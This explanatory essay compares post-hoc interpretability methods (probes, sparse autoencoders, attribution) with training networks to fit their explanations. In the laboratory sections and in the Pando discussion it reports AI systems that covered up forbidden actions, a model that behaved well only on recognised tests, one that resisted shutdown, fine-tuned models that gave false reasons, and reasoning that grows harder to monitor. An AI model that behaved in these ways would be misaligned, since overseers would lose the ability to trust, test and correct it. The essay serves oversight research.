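# Fitting Explanations to Neural Networks versus Training Networks to Fit Their Explanations

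## The gap between a network and its explanation, and two ways to close it

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets these automatically, changing them a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on many examples. The finished network often works well, but reading its weights does not show why. Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how the network gets from an input to an output.

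Such a description rarely matches the network exactly, and researchers can narrow the gap in two ways. They can leave the network as it is and look for a better description, called a *post-hoc explanation*. Or they can use *conformity training*, which means training the network, from the start or after ordinary training, until it matches a form of description they chose beforehand. Both can produce a close match, but a match produced by conformity training may reflect how researchers built the network rather than anything they discovered about it.

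### Activations, features and concepts

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. A chatbot takes in words and produces words, but the layers in between work with long lists of numbers, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. A *neuron* is one of the units that produce these numbers. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that tracks some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. It may involve one neuron or a particular combination of many. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the term "feature" has no settled formal definition.

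A *concept* is a unit of meaning that a person recognises. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a variable that the network computes with, paired with a description for a human reader. This definition is useful because it allows for a description that doesn't match its variable. The units chosen for an explanation, such as named concepts, features or small groups of neurons, make up its *interpretive vocabulary*.

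Ordinary training does not push the variable and the description together, because it scores a network on its predictions, and any internal arrangement that predicts well will do. Sharkey and colleagues collect examples of how much the resulting methods can differ from human ones. Image classifiers rely on texture more than people do, and may recognise an elephant by its hide rather than its shape. Some identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. A small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which in effect treats numbers as rotations around a circle. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and an explanation in terms of adding and carrying would have been easy to follow but false.

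Individual neurons can also be hard to interpret. Researchers who first tried to read networks one neuron at a time found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the activations before they can interpret them. The standard tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

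Recent work disputes how tangled networks are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these results hold up, part of the gap came from the tools rather than the networks, which is a reason to keep working on the explanation. They would not settle the matter, though, because someone could correctly name every part of the modular-addition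 network and still be surprised by the procedure it uses.

### Two optimisation problems

Write M for the network, E for the explanation and D(M, E) for the distance between them, for instance the average squared difference between the network's output and the output that the explanation predicts. Post-hoc explanation holds M fixed and solves

minimise over E: D(M, E) + Ω(E)

where Ω(E) is a penalty on complexity. Without the penalty the best explanation of a network would be a copy of the network. Conformity training searches over networks instead:

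minimise over M: L(M) + γ · D(M, E)

Here L(M) is the task loss, which measures how badly the network predicts, and γ sets how much extra task loss is acceptable for a closer match between the network and its explanation. When γ = 0, this is ordinary training.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) presents both problems. LIME, a widely used post-hoc tool, solves the first one locally. It samples inputs near the case in question and fits a simple function, usually a linear one, to the network's outputs there. The paper's own method, ExpO, reduces this same error during training. At each step it samples points around a training example, fits a linear function to the network's current outputs, and adds the error of that fit to the loss. ExpO therefore encourages the network to have a good linear explanation near each example, without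 specifying which inputs that explanation should rely on. Other methods also constrain the explanation's content, by penalising a network for relying on an input that it should ignore. Still others allow only networks whose structure makes D zero from the outset.

Training a network to fit its explanation lets the user do something about a bad explanation, whereas Plumb and colleagues observe that a user with a fixed network usually has no recourse. It also makes failure harder to see. A post-hoc explanation leaves a measurable *residual*, the part of the prediction it does not account for, but training can reduce D in more than one way, and the value of D does not show which.

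### One target, three outcomes

For example, suppose the target is y = 3a + b, where a and b are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and the interpretive vocabulary contains only a. The variance of y is 9 + 1 = 10.

An ordinary network learns y exactly. The best available explanation of it is 3a, which omits b and so leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. The task error is zero because the network has not been modified.

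If a network is trained under the second problem with a very large γ, it drops b and outputs 3a. The gap is zero, the explanation is complete, and the mean squared task error is 1. With smaller values of γ, the best network keeps b with weight 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 1 it keeps half of b, and the gap and the task error are both 0.25. At γ = 9 the gap is 0.01 and the task error is 0.81. As γ grows, the explanation gets better because the network has less in it to explain, and no one learns what b is or what it was doing.

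The third outcome arises when the network has a slot, an internal variable labelled "a", through which its prediction must pass. Training can fill the slot with z = a + b/3 and output 3z, which equals 3a + b. The task error is zero and the output is exactly three times the slot, as the explanation states, but the label is wrong because the slot also contains b. A reading of 2 may mean that a is 2 and b is 0, or that a is 1 and b is 3. Because z correlates with a at 0.95, a quick check of the label would probably miss the error. A tenth of the variance of z comes from b, and this is the same tenth that the post-hoc account left in its residual.

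The training objective favors the mislabelled network. If D compares the output with three times the slot's value, that network scores zero on both terms at every value of γ, while the network that outputs 3a scores 1. Adding a penalty on the squared difference between z and a helps only a little if the two errors are weighted equally. With the output fixed at three times the slot, the best slot value moves from a + 0.33b to a + 0.3b.

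The example separates two properties that are often both called "faithful." An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the parts it names. It has *semantic faithfulness* if the human label on a part correctly describes what that part encodes. Researchers test causal faithfulness by *intervention*, which means deliberately changing an internal variable and observing the output. In the third network, raising the slot by 1 raises the output by 3, as the explanation predicts, so causal faithfulness is perfect even though semantic faithfulness fails. Madsen and colleagues divide the two properties into five formal conditions and class *leakage*, where a concept variable contains information that its label does not mention, as a semantic failure of this type.

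Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) give a practical version of the distinction in *INTERPRETO*. They say a user can simulate a model by predicting the concept values from the input and then the output from the concept values. With the third network, the second step always works, but the first step is off by b/3. A user whose vocabulary includes only "a" cannot correct that error.

An explanation can fit a model's predictions well without being causally faithful to the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly accurately. But changing only the recorded race would not change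 the prediction. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

The network that outputs 3a passes both tests but has a squared error of 1. That error is its *capability cost*, the performance lost or extra compute needed because the network must be interpretable.

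### Counting the cost

One way to measure how much capability a network loses by being interpretable is to train an interpretable network and an ordinary one with the same amount of computation and compare their losses. Another is to measure how much more computation the interpretable network needs to reach the same loss. A third is to compare networks with the same number of weights, letting the amount of training computation differ.

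These two measures can make the same gap look small or large. Suppose loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so that ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. An interpretable network whose loss is 12% higher at equal compute then needs ten times the compute to reach the same loss. In the example above, a network confined to "a" has an extra loss of 1 at equal compute, but the compute it needs to reach equal loss is infinite, because no amount of training will recover b from an input that leaves it out.

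Loss is also commonly converted into compute for post-hoc explanations, where it instead measures how much the explanation missed. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the loss rose to that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This rise is a *substitution loss gap*, the increase in prediction loss when an explanation's reconstruction replaces the real activations. GPT-4's own performance is unaffected unless someone runs it with the SAE in place.

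Madsen and colleagues measure in two ways how much a built-in layer of concepts reduces a language model's performance. In training runs at matched compute, they find a small gap that does not grow with scale. They also compare their 8-billion-weight model with others of similar size, and it scores within about 10% of the others' benchmark average. Those models had 2 to 16 times more training compute, so the shortfall reflects both the concept layer and the difference in compute. The matched runs are therefore better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, while the comparison by size is more relevant to a buyer who wants to know how good the available model is.

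The apparent loss of accuracy also depends on which models are compared. Rudin criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as interpretability rises. The curve is not based on data, and Rudin asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. A weak ordinary network can cause the opposite error, because a network trained to fit its explanation can then appear to lose no accuracy. None of these measures includes the work of drawing up a vocabulary and labelling data with it.

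### Rudin's case, and the case for leaving networks alone

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation wherever the stakes are high, as in bail, medicine and credit. One of her reasons is that no explanation can agree with a black box everywhere, because it would then equal the black box and could replace it. An explanation that is right 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one decision in ten, and a person facing a single decision cannot tell whether it is one of those.

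How much this matters depends on how the unexplained tenth is spread across inputs. The account 3a also leaves a tenth unexplained, but it is slightly off on almost every input, typically by about 1 where the outputs vary by about 3. That is accurate enough for an engineer looking for the main influence on a system. But good average accuracy doesn't help a defendant who receives the wrong reason, and a single fidelity score doesn't distinguish small errors on almost every input from serious errors on a few.

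Rudin also argues that accuracy often doesn't require a black box, though people accept black boxes because they believe it does. For data in well-defined columns, Rudin finds little difference between deep networks and much simpler models once the data is properly prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models and correct the data brought significantly larger gains. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

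Rudin's explanation for such results is the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that predict about equally well on a given dataset. Finite data usually leave this set large, and a large and varied set probably contains something simple. The remedy is then to search for the simple member directly. For rule lists and decision trees Rudin minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

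which resembles the conformity problem with its exchange rate written out. At λ = 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

The argument is strong when the vocabulary is adequate. In the example, adding "b" to the vocabulary makes 3a + b both exact and readable. Without "b", no readable model gets the error below 1, however many good models exist. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables whose columns already have names. COMPAS was opaque because its owner kept it secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation points to a model people could otherwise interpret, so it is weak evidence about neural networks in particular. For images, Rudin concedes that interpretability has no clear definition, and offers a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with learned prototypes. It was about as accurate as the network it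 was built from, but harder to train. This result is encouraging, but a bird classifier is very different from a general-purpose language model.

One argument for leaving capable networks alone is that, as Sharkey and colleagues report, many attempts to train for interpretable activations have not been competitive in performance, and superposition returned anyway. The results of Madsen and colleagues seriously challenge the performance objection, though they cover only one family of designs, with up to 8 billion weights. Another argument is that people could learn new ideas from these networks. Some networks predict protein structures that people cannot work out unaided, and Sharkey and colleagues hope to learn from their internal representations. A vocabulary fixed in advance contains only ideas that somebody has already had. Rudin argues that a transparent model might find the same pattern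 if its designer made it flexible enough. That is plausible for a risk score, but much less so when nobody knows what the pattern looks like.

Madsen and colleagues object that post-hoc explanations are arbitrary in a deeper way. Two networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so even a faithful explanation depends on which network training happened to produce. This makes the Rashomon set a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the task from a single network, but not for someone who has to understand a particular network because it is in use.

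That need has become more pressing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing networks completely and towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Anthropic's, carried out cyberattacks on real targets or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model during the incident, and retraining it to be legible would not tell them, because that would produce a different model.

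## Explaining a network without changing it

An explanation of a network as it stands can take several forms, such as a list of scores for the inputs, a small classifier or a dictionary of features. Each form has its own measure of fit, and a wrong or useless explanation can still score highly on it.

### Scoring the inputs

*Input attribution* scores each part of an input for its influence on one output. The parts are the applicant's details in a loan model, and words or pieces of words in a language model. Some methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Others remove an input by replacing it with zero, an average or a blank, and measure how much the output changes.

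A *local surrogate* such as LIME gets its scores from the simple function g that it fits around one case x. It chooses g to minimise

sum over i of wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, the xᵢ are the samples near x, and Ω(g) is the complexity penalty from before. The weight wᵢ shrinks as xᵢ gets further from x. If g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation, and the remaining error measures how well g fits f near x.

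A good fit may only mean that the user sampled too narrowly. Suppose a model approves every loan application with an income above 50 and refuses the rest, and an applicant with an income of 49 wants to know why they were refused. If all the samples lie within 0.5 of 49, the model refuses all of them, so the best surrogate is a constant that fits perfectly and gives income a coefficient of zero. The model's gradient at 49 is also zero. If the samples are spread evenly from 39 to 59 and weighted equally, the best straight line explains only about 74% of the variance, but it is more useful to the applicant because its large coefficient for income shows that income mattered.

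A different problem with deletion is that it can give the network an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training example. A network that computes x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂) gives the same output on those examples for every value of k, so the training data don't determine k. If both inputs are 1 and an analyst sets x₂ to 0, the output changes from 1 to 1 + k. The network does behave this way, but only on an input that would never occur, and the size of the effect is an accident of training. The gradient with respect to x₂ is −k, so it is equally arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues make the related complaint that attribution often measures sensitivity to tiny changes rather than the effect of a change that would matter to a person.

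### Reading activations with a probe

Attribution skips over everything between input and output. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one of the layers in between. The researcher collects that layer's activations h for many inputs, labels each input for some property, such as whether the text is in French, and fits

p = σ(w·h + c)

Here p is the predicted probability that the text is in French, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w and c are the weights that training adjusts. The score is the probe's accuracy on inputs it was not fitted to.

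A probe's high accuracy shows that the layer contains the information but, as Madsen and colleagues point out, not that the network uses it. Consider a network that takes in a and b, keeps both in its hidden layer, and outputs 3a. A probe recovers b perfectly, yet changing b inside the network doesn't change the output. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can steer it, which means adding or subtracting a direction such as w while the network runs, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

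Probes can succeed even on an untrained network. Random weights scramble the input, but a classifier can often undo the scrambling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists probing, attribution, SAEs and even causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions.

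### Building a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label. An SAE needs no labels, because it learns its dictionary by compressing and rebuilding the activations themselves. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation ĥ:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

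ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction in activation space, and ĥ is a sum of the few directions whose features are active. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the feature strengths, rewards using few of them. Some newer designs drop the second term and set the number of active features directly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each of its activation vectors has 2,304 numbers, their dictionaries had 73,728 features, and between 80 and 320 of these were active at a time.

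The SAE's features come without names. A person or, more often, another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. Training the SAE does not test that description, so semantic faithfulness depends on a separate step.

Minimising the loss can also produce the wrong units. Suppose a network stores "red" along one axis and "round" along another, and uses the two independently. A red, round object produces the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with those two axes reconstructs it from two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that also contains a "red and round" direction of length 1 needs only one feature of strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the merged feature.

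Researchers often score reconstruction by the substitution loss gap. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) argued that the usual way of reporting this gap made SAEs look much better than they were. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying how features interact requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which may reduce performance further.

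Papers often reported the share of loss "recovered" instead. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, deleting a layer's activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction gives 2.4. The SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. But if loss falls with compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, a model trained with about one thirty-eighth of the compute would also reach a loss of 2.4. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of SAEs for GPT-4, agreed in a reply to Bushnaq that the recovered share gives misleadingly large numbers. Tuning the SAE or the model can narrow the gap between the original loss and the loss with the SAE.

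### Random dictionaries score well too

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

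When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (a cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK's success in the easy case shows that recovery is possible, but in the harder case the variance explained could not be used to tell which SAE had found more features.

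On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they restricted. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine what each feature responds to, at random values. A milder version let the decoder's directions change but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

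The researchers used four scores to evaluate the features. Explained variance measures how well the features reconstruct the network's activations. Description accuracy measures how well one language model can predict which passages activate a feature, using a description written by another. Single-feature probing tests how well one feature detects a property such as sentiment. Causal editing swaps feature values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

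| Score | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU design) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Description accuracy (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Single-feature probing (BatchTopK, 225 active features) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

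Guessing would score 0.5 on description accuracy and on probing. The probing result is the most damaging, because fixing every direction at random did not lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary is so large that some of its tens of thousands of features will track almost any property by chance. The salmon example has the same problem. If each of 73,728 features had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 3,700 would pass.

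The other scores are less damaging to SAEs than the paper's summary suggests. The baselines "match" ordinary SAEs only in the milder version, which is not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length chosen by training, and the encoder trains freely. When the directions are completely fixed, explained variance falls from 0.85 to 0.58 and the causal editing score drops by more than 0.1, so training an SAE does achieve something. Still, 0.8 is very close to the start, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. By the cutoff that Korznikov and colleagues used on the artificial data, every feature in the milder version still counts as its random starting vector. A high score isn't evidence until it is compared with a random baseline, so they seem right to present the work as a criticism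 of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Another response is to drop the learned dictionary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary neurons can already be described concisely.

### One network, many explanations

Korznikov and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights. A researcher who publishes the dictionary from one SAE may therefore be describing features that a second run would not find. The theory of sparse dictionaries gives reason to expect this, because the data do not determine a single dictionary without strong assumptions.

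The general name for this problem is *non-identifiability*. An explanation is identifiable if enough evidence would single it out from its rivals. Méloux and colleagues argue that the field must confront non-identifiability to understand why it is so prone to false discoveries and unstable results.

Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on. It might compute "a or b" and "a and b", then output 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Or it might compute "a without b" and "b without a", then output 1 when either is true. Both accounts match the network's output for all four inputs, so we can't tell from its behaviour which method it uses.

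The accounts use different internal variables, so an analyst could try to tell them apart by intervening on the network. The analyst could find one account's variable, such as "a or b", in the activations, switch it off, and see whether the output changes as that account predicts. This requires a mapping between the activations and the account's variables, and the result depends on how flexible that mapping is.

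If the mapping can be any lookup table and each of the four inputs produces a different activation pattern, the analyst can read the variables by listing the values of "a or b" and "a and b" for each pattern's input. The table can also be built to pass intervention tests. For example, if the analyst sets "a or b" to false while "a and b" stays true, the account predicts an output of 0. No input produces that combination, so the table can assign it any unused activation pattern that happens to make the network output 0. A different table does the same for the account based on "a without b", so both accounts pass every test.

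Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, a flexible enough mapping can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. The resulting account correctly predicts the effect of every intervention, so it is perfectly causally faithful by the definition used so far. But the algorithm is in the mapping, where the analyst put it. A post-hoc explanation can therefore be true by construction even though nobody has changed the network.

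Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, makes a match better evidence that the network implements the algorithm, because a linear mapping can do little of the computation itself. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, the test can reject the correct explanation. Choosing how simple the mapping must be therefore requires knowing how the network stores its variables, which a match alone doesn't show.

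Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. For the two switches, an analyst would score both accounts using the same kind of mapping, then try that mapping on an untrained network. If all the scores are high, the analyst has learned about the mapping rather than the network. These tests would not make every explanation unique, but they would show when a rival does equally well.

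### Do explanations help anyone predict a model?

A post-hoc explanation could be useful even if it isn't unique. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness directly by planting known rules in language models and checking whether interpretability tools helped predict the models' decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. The correct answer followed a decision tree that used between one and four of the fields.

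Some copies also learned to give their true rule as the reason for each decision, others learned to give a false rule that used entirely different fields, and the rest learned no explanation. This design addresses a flaw in many earlier tests. If a model will give its rule when asked, a tool may seem to work only because it prompts the model to do so.

For each copy, an investigating system received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for those inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based on this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the remaining 90 inputs. Only the tool's output differed between methods.

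When the models gave truthful explanations of their behavior, asking them worked as well as or better than every tool that examined their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The best of these was relevance patching, which modifies how gradients pass back through the layers. Zhong and colleagues found no reliable benefit from SAEs, circuit tracing, or the logit lens, which converts the activations of intermediate layers directly into word predictions. They then ran an automated search for better methods, but its 78 experiments produced only modest gains over the gradient-based methods.

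They also looked into why most tools failed. Gradient scores varied mainly with whether a field affected the decision, while the other readouts varied mainly with which field it was and what value it held. Those other readouts reflected the model's input rather than its decision, much as a probe can find b in a network whose output doesn't depend on b.

The test probably favours attribution, because the planted rules are about named input fields, which are what attribution scores. The SAEs came from an existing public collection, so their dictionaries predate the planted rules and may have no feature for them. A rule about ten fields in a 2-billion-weight model is also very different from a hidden motive in a frontier system. Zhong and colleagues reply that tools which struggle in a simple setting are unlikely to do better on a real audit. This is persuasive for tools meant to predict specific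 decisions, but less so for tools meant to find things nobody was looking for.

The truthful copies are the most interesting for anyone choosing between changing the explanation and changing the model. Fine-tuning had made them easy to understand, and no tool worked better than asking them. But the same kind of fine-tuning also produced the copies that confidently gave a false rule, and a user who saw only the stated reasons could not tell the two kinds apart.

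A different approach is to ask how much of a model's predictive ability an SAE preserves, and to attach a guarantee to the answer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and treat the result as a proxy for the original model. They use one set of text to collect the features that turn up, and restrict the proxy to those features. On separate text they then measure the terms of a bound:

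loss of the original model ≤ loss of the proxy + reconstruction gap + Δ × mismatch rate + sampling margin

The reconstruction gap is the average size of the substitution loss gap. The mismatch rate is how often a new text needs a feature outside the collected set, and Δ is the most that such a miss can add to the loss. The bound holds with a probability the user chooses in advance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if the right-hand side is below the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens. They obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the later layers were much easier to certify, partly because errors there had fewer layers left to grow through. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

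Beating uniform guessing is a weak test, though. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. Suppose a model's loss is 3 bits and the SAE raises it to 8. The bound is then 8 + 5 = 13 bits plus the smaller terms, which may well stay under 15.6. The certificate would count as informative even though the substitution had ruined the model. The individual terms, especially the reconstruction gap, are more useful than knowing whether the bound beats uniform guessing.

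The certificate also covers only prediction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal leave out whether the features match their labels and whether they are causal units. The bound does not involve either property, so a dictionary of random directions could also get a certificate if it reconstructed well enough.

### What the laboratories do now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In December 2025 it announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that for months they had judged SAEs by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. Nobody could say what a smaller but still non-zero reconstruction error meant.

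The team learned more from tasks with a checkable result. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. SAEs did similarly poorly at making models forget specific knowledge. They did better at discovery, where they helped to reveal that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing, and to extract a hidden goal from another model. The team concluded that SAEs are useful when nobody knows what to look for, but that a dataset built to answer a specific question works better once there is one.

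Nanda and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues also investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, without needing access to the model's internals. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

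Some readers objected that demanding quick, measurable results discourages the curiosity that leads to major discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true. They want part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven research, which they expect to attract more than enough people without encouragement.

Reading a model's written reasoning has since become a less effective way to monitor it. Lindsey gives this as a reason for Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors have to read activations. But fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so Anthropic has put more weight on translating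 activations into text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to explain a language model's activations in words. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, with sentences in place of feature strengths. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate, while the model under study stays fixed.

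The descriptions grew more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it, and other methods supported these findings. On a benchmark in which automated investigators examine a deliberately misaligned model, investigators given the descriptions outperformed the baselines. The benchmark result is better evidence than a reconstruction score because it measures whether the descriptions help an investigator find a known problem.

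As with SAEs, the training objective does not explicitly reward truthful or even readable descriptions. If the first copy wrote "Tuesday" whenever an activation represented French, the second copy could learn the code and reconstruct the activation perfectly. Both copies start out knowing English, so the usual meanings of words are probably the easiest code for them to settle on, but only an outside check can show that they did.

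Anthropic also uses simpler readouts, such as the *Jacobian lens*, which applies a single linear map at each layer to show which concepts a model represents there. Researchers compute the map by averaging gradients over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations, fitting a map to each group, and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. They then filtered out spurious words. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they caution that this is an early result. A linear map is too rigid to invent an algorithm, but analysts' expectations can still influence which readings they discard.

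According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

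## Fine-tuning a trained network around an existing explanation

A language model predicts worse when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations, and the usual remedy is to build a better SAE. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead kept the SAE and adjusted the model in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. This is a mild form of conformity training, because the model has learned its task and changes only enough to work with an explanation already fitted to it.

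### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Chen and colleagues insert a trained SAE after one layer, so that the later layers receive only its reconstruction. They freeze the SAE and the model's original weights, then add small trainable corrections using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). A weight matrix W that used to turn an input x into Wx now produces

Wx + ABx

where A and B are much thinner matrices. A square matrix with 2,304 rows has about 5.3 million entries, while a rank-64 correction to it (64 columns in A and 64 rows in B) has about 295,000. Training changes only A and B, and solves

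minimise over A, B: KL(ŷ, y)

Here y is the original model's probability distribution over the next token, and ŷ is the adapted model's distribution with the SAE in place. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The adapted model is therefore trained to match the original's predictions rather than to predict text better.

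Chen and colleagues can put corrections in every layer when the SAE fixes the number of active features. Other SAEs, including the JumpReLU design, let the number vary, so a correction placed before the SAE could reduce the loss simply by switching on more features. In that case, Chen and colleagues correct only the layers after the SAE. Every feature then still responds to exactly the same inputs, and its label is as accurate as it was before. The corrections change only how later layers use the feature.

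The main experiments used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Training on 15 million tokens closed between 30% and 55% of the substitution loss gap, across different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels, layers and models of up to 27 billion weights. Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on trillions of tokens. The method helped most where the initial gap was large, and it worked better on larger models. Although the average loss improved, the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

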